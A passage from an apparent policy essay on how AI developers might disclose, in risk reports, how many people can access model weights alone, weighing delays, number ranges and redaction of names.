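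The invented developer therefore has reason to hesitate before it publishes "two of them could do so alone". It could close the route first, publish a month later, and report that it had two sole holders until October. The delay is reasonable if it is short and the reviewer knows about the problem from the start. Without a deadline, a developer could postpone its statement for years because there is always another route to close. Three months would be enough to bring a backup under an existing two-person rule. If the route is still open then, the developer should publish the number anyway and leave out anything that would help someone find the two people.

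Publishing a range, such as "between 20 and 30 people", is another compromise. It gives a spy almost no information, but it also hides a rise from 21 to 29. The developer should always give the exact number of sole holders, because the difference between zero and one matters more than the difference between 21 and 29.

Anthropic recognises public safety, privacy, intellectual property and legal duties as reasons to remove text from its Risk Reports. Privacy and safety clearly justify removing names and descriptions of any unfixed route to the weights. The listed reasons offer a much weaker case for removing the number of people who can request or approve access.

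Anthropic also commits to sharing the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. This is a useful check, because an engineer who uses the weight store every day may notice a false sentence that an outside reviewer would miss, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. But 200 readers are far more than the 27 people on the invented developer's list, so a developer that follows this practice should leave names out of the internal report too. Otherwise, the document that explains who can reach the weights will be worth stealing.
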